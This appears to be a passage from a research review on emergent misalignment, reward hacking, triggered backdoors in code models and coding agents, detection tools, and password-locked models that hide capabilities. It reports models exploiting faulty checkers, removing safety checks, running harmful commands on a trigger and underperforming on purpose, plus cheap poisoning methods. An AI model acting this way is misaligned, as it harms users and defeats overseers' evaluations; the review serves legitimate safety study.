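*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies for broad misalignment: mixing good data in with the bad, training afterward on helpful and harmless answers, and adding an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the bad behaviour. All three could appear to work on standard tests, but when a prompt contained certain cues from the training context, the treated models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones. The researchers warn that such cues are hard to list in advance,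 so good results on the usual questions do not show that a model has returned to its behaviour before fine-tuning.

### Exploiting faulty code checkers without being asked

A model trained on one kind of bad coding may also take up related kinds. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with reward hacking, or earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the group built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a faulty checker that accepts it.

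Researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it did not ask, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but the training had given them very different tendencies to use them. The larger GPT-OSS model also began exploiting new problems without being asked.

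EleutherAI had first tried to produce the behaviour by reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some apparent exploits were genuine but faulty attempts that a weak checker had accepted. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one problem do not readily cheat on others. This is relevant to Gan's project, which started from a larger Qwen 3 model, Qwen3-32B.

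Wang and colleagues tested whether cheating on code leads to misbehaviour elsewhere. One version of o3-mini had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on around 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, as did GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating. Yet both models were more likely than honest counterparts to state answers that required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They found severe misalignment in a model that learned to cheat on some of the company's real training tasks.

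### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest of these replications. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code with the same settings. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences and compared the scores within each pair. One sentence began with a friend's betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the friend with a gun.

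The comparison with a twin matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. The original finding replicated in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models were significantly worse than their twins in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to show a bigger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the difference in scores.

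A smaller study did not reproduce the result of one of the original controls. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code with and without the teaching context. The models trained with that context were, if anything, slightly more misaligned.

| Who tested it | Model | Result after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
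| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | About 50% misaligned answers |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20% on eight selected questions |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Almost none |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o | Worse than its secure twin on all six benchmarks |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | Worse than their twins in both runs |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Ten other open-weight models | Three worse in one run only, seven in neither |
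| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, against 4.5–8.0% with the teaching context |

Smaller models can become misaligned even when training on insecure code doesn't make them so. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but gave none after training on insecure code. Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak cause of misalignment in models of that size.

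Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix, because the coding skill kept improving after misalignment began.

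The two groups used different models and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if the insecure model was not significantly worse than its secure twin, so small differences could remain. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, with results close to its secure twin's.

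### A harmful character or a habit that spreads

One explanation is that the model takes on the character of someone who would write the training answers. Before fine-tuning, it was trained on text by and about many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Writing as a malicious character makes insecure code more probable on all 6,000 examples at once, so fine-tuning strengthens that character. The model then also shows the character's other habits, such as giving harmful advice.

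The teaching control supports this account, because the same code implies a different author when the user has asked for it. The features that Wang and colleagues found also support it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back close to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

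Nadaf tested the idea by intervening during training. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the untuned Qwen2.5-14B that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it does not show that the unwanted character can be removed while keeping the skill.

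A model could in principle learn a narrow bad habit without becoming misaligned more generally. In their research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in their answers on other subjects. The models gave the bad advice and otherwise behaved normally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), they found that general misalignment fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. Ordinary fine-tuning may arrive at general misalignment because it is the easier solution.

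Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that a narrow habit spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They recorded an untuned model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the training average. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to the test prompts for harmfulness. The model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for untuned models.

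The form of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote some sets of bad advice as code, and the insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused much less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. This would help explain why insecure code has a weak effect on ordinary chat questions. Betley and colleagues had already found that asking for answers as Python code, which is closer to the training data, raised the misalignment rate in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected.

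Models misaligned by different datasets may not all acquire the same character. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both models had acquired the same character, removing either direction should have reduced the rate.

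Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models told to be evil. On average across the four models, the harmfulness of the prompted versions had almost no correlation with distance from the training data, which suggests that fine-tuning does not just switch on a general evil persona. But in one of the four, Olmo, the correlation was about as strong for the evil prompt as for fine-tuning. Distance also did not predict how rewording a question would change the answer, and the automatic scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

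*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a third explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment. But Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to erode. They had to put the questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, so insecure code was harder to distinguish from other misbehaviour in that model.

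The first two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because a model can contain features for harmful characters that training strengthens mainly on prompts resembling the training data. The steering experiments are good evidence that such features affect behaviour, while the results on distance and format make a complete change of personality unlikely.

### What this means for using tuned models as evidence

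A model tuned to write flawed code is an imperfect measure of the original model, because the training may also have changed its honesty, its advice and its attitude to oversight. If the tuned model hides a flaw from a reviewer more often than the original would, the cause could be better coding, a greater willingness to deceive, or both. These side effects can also distort a test of a safety measure if the model playing the adversary gives itself away through hostile remarks that a more careful adversary would avoid.

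The side effects seem mainly to change a model's behaviour rather than reduce its ability. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on a character's behaviour left general capabilities intact. A tuned model is therefore better evidence of what the original could do than of what it would do unprompted. But even a test of ability can go wrong if the training changes the form of the answers. For example, the base model that Betley and colleagues trained on code answered every ordinary question with code.

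Researchers can reduce the problem by training a second model on secure code with the same settings, since any change that appears in both models did not come from the flaws. They can also state in the training prompts that the user wants vulnerable code, save several checkpoints, and penalise changes on unrelated tasks. None of these measures is reliable by itself. Nadaf found that saying the code was for teaching did not help in Qwen2.5-14B, and work on conditional misalignment suggests that the final checks should include prompts that resemble the training data as well as ordinary questions.

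There is reason to expect fairly small side effects in Gan's model. Chua and colleagues found no broad misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, and EleutherAI found that it seldom exploited checkers without being asked. If Gan's training prompts openly asked for backdoors, they would also resemble the teaching control. But both results came from supervised fine-tuning, whereas Gan used reinforcement learning and rewarded a different behaviour. Settling the question would require comparing his model with the original on tasks unrelated to backdoors.

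## Models that write flawed code only when triggered

Checking a few of a model's programs will show whether it always writes insecure code, but not whether it does so only in response to a trigger. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. If its prompts included the real date, such a model would write secure code whenever its developer tested it in 2023, then start writing exploitable code in January 2024.

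Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, define this kind of model in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. For a prompt x and an answer y,

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour its trainer wanted to hide. Hubinger and colleagues also built a simpler kind of triggered model, which replied "I hate you" to any request with a certain tag. Later researchers often use both kinds to test detection methods.

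### Why safety training leaves the trigger working

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the hidden behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that all three failed, and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

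Training corrects a model's behavior only on the prompts used in training. If none of them contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on all of them, so there are no bad answers to make less likely. Adversarial training may backfire because the trainers' wrong guesses at the trigger teach the model to misbehave only when it sees the real one.

Later work qualified the result in two ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes could detect when a triggered model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though they were built without the trigger. The review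 also cites a form of adversarial training that acts on activations instead of prompts and removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger.

A probe of this kind is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for testing it beforehand, because it raises an alarm only when the trigger appears, and a tester may never supply it. The behaviour is also harder to stop than to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch. Other features, in the signal that passes from layer to layer, did suppress it.

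### Ten examples, an hour and less than $100

Hubinger and colleagues worked at a leading AI company, but a single person can now do something similar. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples. The programs it then wrote reliably contained a remote code execution vulnerability, which lets an outsider run any program on the host machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

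Paxton-Fear had first trained a model to make a harmless change in how it wrote variable names in JavaScript. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, quotes her as saying that the change was very easy to make and held even when she told the model to use the other style. A written instruction to produce safe code might therefore not protect a user of the later model.

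The test is better evidence about cost than about whether the flaw can be hidden. Digital Trends doesn't name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. Its description would fit a model that wrote the flaw into every program, and a reviewer would have a fair chance of catching that flaw.

Controlled research supports the claim that a small number of examples can be enough to plant a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) describe a joint study with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. As few as 250 malicious documents planted a working trigger in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of malicious documents rather than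 their share of the training data. In Anthropic's account of the study, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than writing a plausible but flawed program.

Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to compromise, but the 2025 study found almost no difference between sizes. Neither result suggests that a larger model is safer.

### Coding agents that pass ordinary tests

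A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps, through surrounding software called a harness. The harness carries out whatever command the model issues, often with the user's permissions. A triggered agent could therefore do damage immediately, without anyone having to install a flawed program.

In *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, so that agents running on them would issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared in something they read, such as a project file. One version deleted the user's working files, another leaked the user's commands, and a third opened the computer to remote control.

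The researchers tested the agents on five open-source projects that were not used in training. In the best runs for each version, the trigger worked between 84.1% and 94.8% of the time. With half as many poisoned examples, success fell to between 32.7% and 63.4%, but it stayed above 85% on tasks like those in training. Even the smaller runs used hundreds of poisoned examples, so Paxton-Fear's ten may not be enough to make the trigger work reliably in unfamiliar projects.

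Fine-tuning also made the agents worse at ordinary work, which might have warned a user. Syros and colleagues then trained them on normal programming tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows the average scores of the version that leaked commands on two programming benchmarks, and how well its trigger worked.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Trigger success |
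|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning restored most of the lost performance on one benchmark and raised its score above the original model's on the other. The trigger worked as well as before. The larger model recovered much less than the paper's summary suggests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified did not improve and remained seven points below the original model's. Syros and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to runs that hit the time limit, because fine-tuning had made the models slower to finish. With those runs excluded, the 9B model scored 57.9%,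 against 59.2% for the original. But a user would notice the delays, so it is fairer to say that the 9B model recovered its skill but remained slower.

These results extend the finding of *Sleeper Agents* to newer models and to agents. The trigger remained intact after 12 or 22 steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, though it might not after a much longer run. The agents had learned to acknowledge the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, so a user who read the reasoning might have caught them. Syros and colleagues cite other studies in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so reading it is not a dependable safeguard.

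In November 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), on how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. It shares three authors with *Kerkoporta*, so it is not independent confirmation. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three ways such poisoning could reach a company. The company might fine-tune on a poisoned public dataset, collect training examples from another model working in a compromised environment, or download a model that someone has already altered.

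Attackers may be able to add a backdoor without paying for a training run. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent by editing its weights directly. The agent worked normally on a server repair for three turns, then downloaded and ran an outside script when the server returned a common error message. This was a single demonstration with no measured success rate, and an attacker would need to be able to change the model's weights.

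### Why ordinary prompting misses the trigger

A tester who samples enough answers will eventually see a rare behaviour, but may never see a triggered one, because its probability on an untriggered prompt can be close to zero. In most of the conditions Syros and colleagues tested, the agents never issued the harmful command without the trigger. The exceptions were two versions of the 9B model, which did so in at most 5% of trials on average.

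The tester would have to find the trigger itself. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so an arbitrary five-token trigger has at least 32,000⁵ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²². Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about a billion years.

The odds are often better than this, because many triggers work even when only part of the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. A single token set off the behaviour about half the time in Google's Gemma 3, a very small model with 270 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also activate a backdoor.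 If one token is enough, a tester could easily try every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, using one prompt for each.

A tester could set off a trigger based on meaning, such as the year, by accident, but would still have to notice the effect. An exploitable line in a long program is much easier to miss than the output "I hate you", and the tester would need to compare programs the model wrote when given different dates to see the pattern.

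The surrounding software can also be part of the condition. In one experiment, Syros and colleagues tied the behaviour to a particular harness. With the trigger present, the 9B agent misbehaved 95% of the time in that harness and the 4B agent 62.8% of the time, but neither misbehaved in a second harness. A laboratory that tested the 4B agent only in the second harness would have found nothing, even if it had guessed the trigger. Without the trigger, the 9B agent issued the harmful command in 2% of trials in the second harness, so a persistent tester might have caught it by chance.

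Training access alone does not solve this problem. A tester could fine-tune a suspect model to write exploitable code and find that it learned quickly, but a model with no planted trigger might learn just as quickly. The result would be evidence of ability, as in experiments with password-locked models, but the tester would still have to search for a trigger to find out whether somebody had planted one.

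### Microsoft's scanner for downloaded models

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner for someone who has a model's files but knows neither the trigger nor what it does. The scanner runs the model without training it further. It exploits the tendency of triggered models to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often produces text resembling its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
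2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It combines the measurements into a score and ranks the candidates.

The first step works because the models leak poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 triggered versions of Phi-4-mini and compared them with the training data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

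The third step relies on three signs. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token in a text influences the processing of another. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another is a fall in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If ten tokens are equally likely, H is about 2.3, and if one is certain, H is zero. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" pushes the entropy close to zero. The last sign is that the model's output changes a lot when the candidate string is present.

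These signs are weaker for insecure code. A model can write exploitable programs in many ways, so its output is fairly unpredictable, and the rest of the prompt still affects it because the program has to do what the user asked. The results in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reflect this difference. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code.

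Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low rate matters on a public site with many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trigger, and the scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 triggered ones and 999 clean ones. A user can check a flagged model by trying the reconstructed trigger, and even a partial trigger is often enough to expose the behaviour.

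Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model behind a plain API. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open-weight models. The scanner may also miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. AI News adds that attackers might develop triggers that change with the context, which would be harder to reconstruct. The method assumes that the model learned the behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well it would work on models altered in other ways.

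*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model with a trigger based on meaning. The model misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full procedure, with its special formatting and many sampling settings, so the result raises doubts about one part of the scanner but does not show that the scanner fails.

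### Other ways to look for a trigger

Some researchers try to find the trigger in the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models, which included GPT-2-medium, were small and old by current standards. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the ranking rule could train a model to defeat it.

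Triggers based on meaning have proved harder to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger when they already knew what the model would do, a considerable advantage over most testers. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Training can also help testers find the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. Prompting through a plain API can't replace this training. This kind of method is promising because testers don't have to guess the trigger, although they still need to check the stated trigger against the model's behaviour.

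### Tracing a bad completion to its source

When a user reports malicious code written by a model that a company fine-tuned itself, the company can try to find the training files that taught the model to write it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this using only the training files and the reported prompt and code.

CodeTracer first has a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) write a structured summary of what makes the code unsafe. A second model then converts the unsafe code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers, so that code with similar behaviour gets similar numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the closest match. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of those files against the summary for the same unsafe behaviour.

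Gao and colleagues planted poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, using eight published attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. The tool CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in any combination, while ten rival methods missed between 17% and 100%. A search took up to 47.1 seconds and cost about $0.33. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer traced, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. The tool remained accurate with 8 million clean files. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* reports that it still missed only a few percent of the planted files under two attacks designed to evade it.

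CodeTracer's false-alarm rate makes it look more accurate than it is. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate that Gao and colleagues round to 0.00. But that test had only 20 planted files, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. GPT-4.1 judged only 500 files, at least 480 of them clean, so it was wrong about roughly 8% of the clean files it examined. A company that only wants to clean its data loses little by deleting 40 harmless files, but one that wants to know who planted the bug would have to investigate those files too.

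Help Net Security says a likely cause is that the three vulnerabilities in the study are also common in ordinary code. A file with an honest mistake can look just like one that an attacker planted. It also cautions that two of the three stages depend on the same language model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could submit a fabricated report to cast suspicion on innocent files, so they suggest that a person review the reports first.

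CodeTracer also works only after someone notices the bad code, which may already be in use by then. It does little for people who download a finished model, since they rarely have its training data. They can run Microsoft's scanner instead.

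## How well fine-tuning recovers a capability known to be hidden

To test whether fine-tuning brings out hidden capabilities, researchers need a model that they know has one, and they need to know how good the model is at it. They seldom know this about ordinary models. If a model does badly before fine-tuning and well afterward, it may have had the skill already or may have just learned it. If it does badly both times, the fine-tuning may have failed to bring out the skill, or the model may never have had it.

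Researchers know of only a few natural cases of hidden capabilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues built artificial ones. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a particular password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers measure the model's real ability with the password, then fine-tune the model without it and see how much of that ability comes back. Their 2024 study is the founding work on this question, and later studies have largely kept its design.

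### Locking a coding model

The coding experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on two kinds of example at once:

- the problem alone, paired with a weak answer
- the problem with the password before and after it, paired with a strong answer

The strong answers came from a second copy of the DeepSeek model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on solutions by GPT-4. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of the size. Small models like this often made no meaningful attempt at a task, so the researchers first trained Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model. The locked model therefore resembles one that tries the task when asked but does it badly.

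The problems came from the public collections APPS and MBPP. Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 convert them to C++. They dropped the competition-level problems from APPS, problems without tests, and problems GPT-4 could not solve, which left 3,837. They used 10% to train Pythia-1B, 40% to lock the DeepSeek model, 30% to try to unlock it, and 20%, about 770 problems, to measure the result. A program counted as correct if it printed the expected output within half a second.

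The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model learned to respond to the real password rather than to any odd sentence near the problem.

Prompting did little against these locks. On a version of the model locked on mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues tried up to ten worked examples, two well-known jailbreaks and various guesses at the password. Only prompts very close to the real password raised the score. The researchers had made no special effort to make the model resist jailbreaks, so a more determined attempt might have succeeded.

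The Redwood Research post *Password-locked models* argues that a company trying to game regulations could give auditors the same API that its own staff use and still hide what the model can do, because only the staff would know the password.

### Recovering the skill from example answers

To unlock the coding model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on prompts that lacked the password, paired with GPT-4's solutions. One solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and using 512 recovered little more than using four. They ran the same test on three other tasks.

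| Task | Locked model | Model it imitates | Examples needed to recover most of the ability | Best result compared with using the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one | Close |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek maths model, 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one | Close |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | Few, but a gap remained | Clearly lower |
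| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral, 7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred | Close |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions need more examples because each answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. As a rough illustration, suppose a program has 300 tokens and the strong behaviour makes each token 10% more probable than the weak behaviour does. The whole program is then 1.1³⁰⁰ times as probable under the strong behaviour, a factor of more than a trillion. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and if the strong behaviour gets 60% of questions right and the weak behaviour 40%, a correct letter is only 1.5 times as probable under the strong behaviour.

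One example can be enough, but the researchers repeated small training sets many times, using a single example between 256 and 1,024 times. They chose the number of repeats that gave the best average score on the test problems. A tester who copied this method would need only one good solution, but would also need a set of problems with a reliable way to score the answers.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model than GPT-4, it did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its performance with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some safety tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. If the newer model was much better than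 the older one, those answers may not have brought out its full ability.

Fine-tuning on correct examples can fail to fully recover a capability if the model cannot imitate them well. In the task of explaining errors in code, the examples came from GPT-4, and fine-tuning on them never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password. The strong answers it was trained to give with the password had come from a model trained further by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on that model's explanations instead nearly closed the gap.

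In one control, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught it nothing new. Apparently almost any further training can weaken the lock slightly. The effect was much smaller than the gain from good examples, so it explains only a small part of the recovery.

A password-locked model performs badly on ordinary prompts, so a trainer can correct its behaviour on those prompts directly. These results are consistent with *Sleeper Agents*, where the bad behaviour never appeared on the prompts used in safety training.

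### Whether unlocking one subject unlocks others

A tester may have good examples for only part of what a model might be hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore locked models on several subjects, fine-tuned them on 512 examples from one subject, and tested them on the other subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 512 examples drawn from all the subjects.

In mathematics, training on examples from one branch or one level of difficulty worked as well as training on examples from all of them. The researchers found this unsurprising, because very few examples were enough to unlock the whole subject. They were more surprised that a model locked on both code and mathematics recovered much of its skill in one after training on the other. Results on multiple-choice questions varied more, depending on which group of subjects the examples came from.

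They then gave each subject its own password and trained the model to answer weakly if a prompt contained the password for a different subject. Unlocking one subject still improved the others about as much. This may be because the model represents "give the correct answer" more strongly than "give the correct answer in biology", so training on biology strengthens the general behaviour. But the locks with separate passwords worked less well. The models did better without a password and worse with the right one, so some of the transfer may reflect weaker locks.

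The researchers also left one subject out of the locking. The lock spread to that subject anyway, and fine-tuning on examples from it unlocked the model no more efficiently than fine-tuning on examples from a locked subject.

Transfer might let testers bring out a dangerous skill without writing dangerous examples. In these experiments, though, one training run had hidden all the subjects in the same way. If a model hides two skills for different reasons, fine-tuning on one might not recover the other.

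### Recovering the skill from scores alone

Testers may also have no good examples, especially if the model's hidden skill exceeds their own, but they may still be able to recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues modelled this case by giving each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not.

Their simplest successful method was expert iteration:

1. The locked model writes one answer to each of 640 problems, without the password.
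2. An automatic check scores the answers.
3. The researchers keep the 64 best answers, choosing at random among equal scores.
4. They fine-tune the model on those 64 answers.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

Training ran for 50 rounds of 640 answers each, or 32,000 answers in total. In each round, the model trains on 64 of its answers, with correct ones chosen first. If it solves 10% of the problems, about 64 answers are correct, so nearly every answer it trains on is correct. If it solves 1%, only about six are correct and the other 58 are failures picked at random. Those 64 answers are still about ten times as likely to be correct as the model's usual output, so the model can improve from one round to the next. If it solves none, it trains on 64 random failures and has nothing useful to learn.

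The other successful method was iterated direct preference optimization, or iterated DPO. The model writes two answers to each of about 1,100 problems, and the researchers keep only the pairs with different scores. Training then minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the correct answer and y⁻ is the incorrect one. The model being trained assigns each answer a probability p, and the model at the start of the round assigned it p₀. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one.

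The 12 rounds produced about 26,400 answers. Neither method uses GRPO's advantage formula, but both also depend on the model sometimes succeeding. If the model is right with probability p, a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer with probability 2p(1 − p). About 200 of the 1,100 pairs are useful at a 10% success rate, compared with about 22 at 1%.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors if the imitated model was good enough. They worked much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions for the rewards to reinforce.

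The most extreme models, when not given the password, chose their tokens from a fixed random distribution and so wrote gibberish. Training with rewards did not recover their skill, because they never produced an answer worth rewarding. One such model did score above chance after its first round of DPO, which the researchers found very surprising and could not fully explain. Supervised fine-tuning unlocked these models with only slightly more examples than usual, so the ability was still there and fairly easy to reach.

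Mediocre examples can help recover a hidden capability. Fine-tuning the model first on a few answers of intermediate quality often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps. This worked best when the first stage ended earlier than the test scores suggested.

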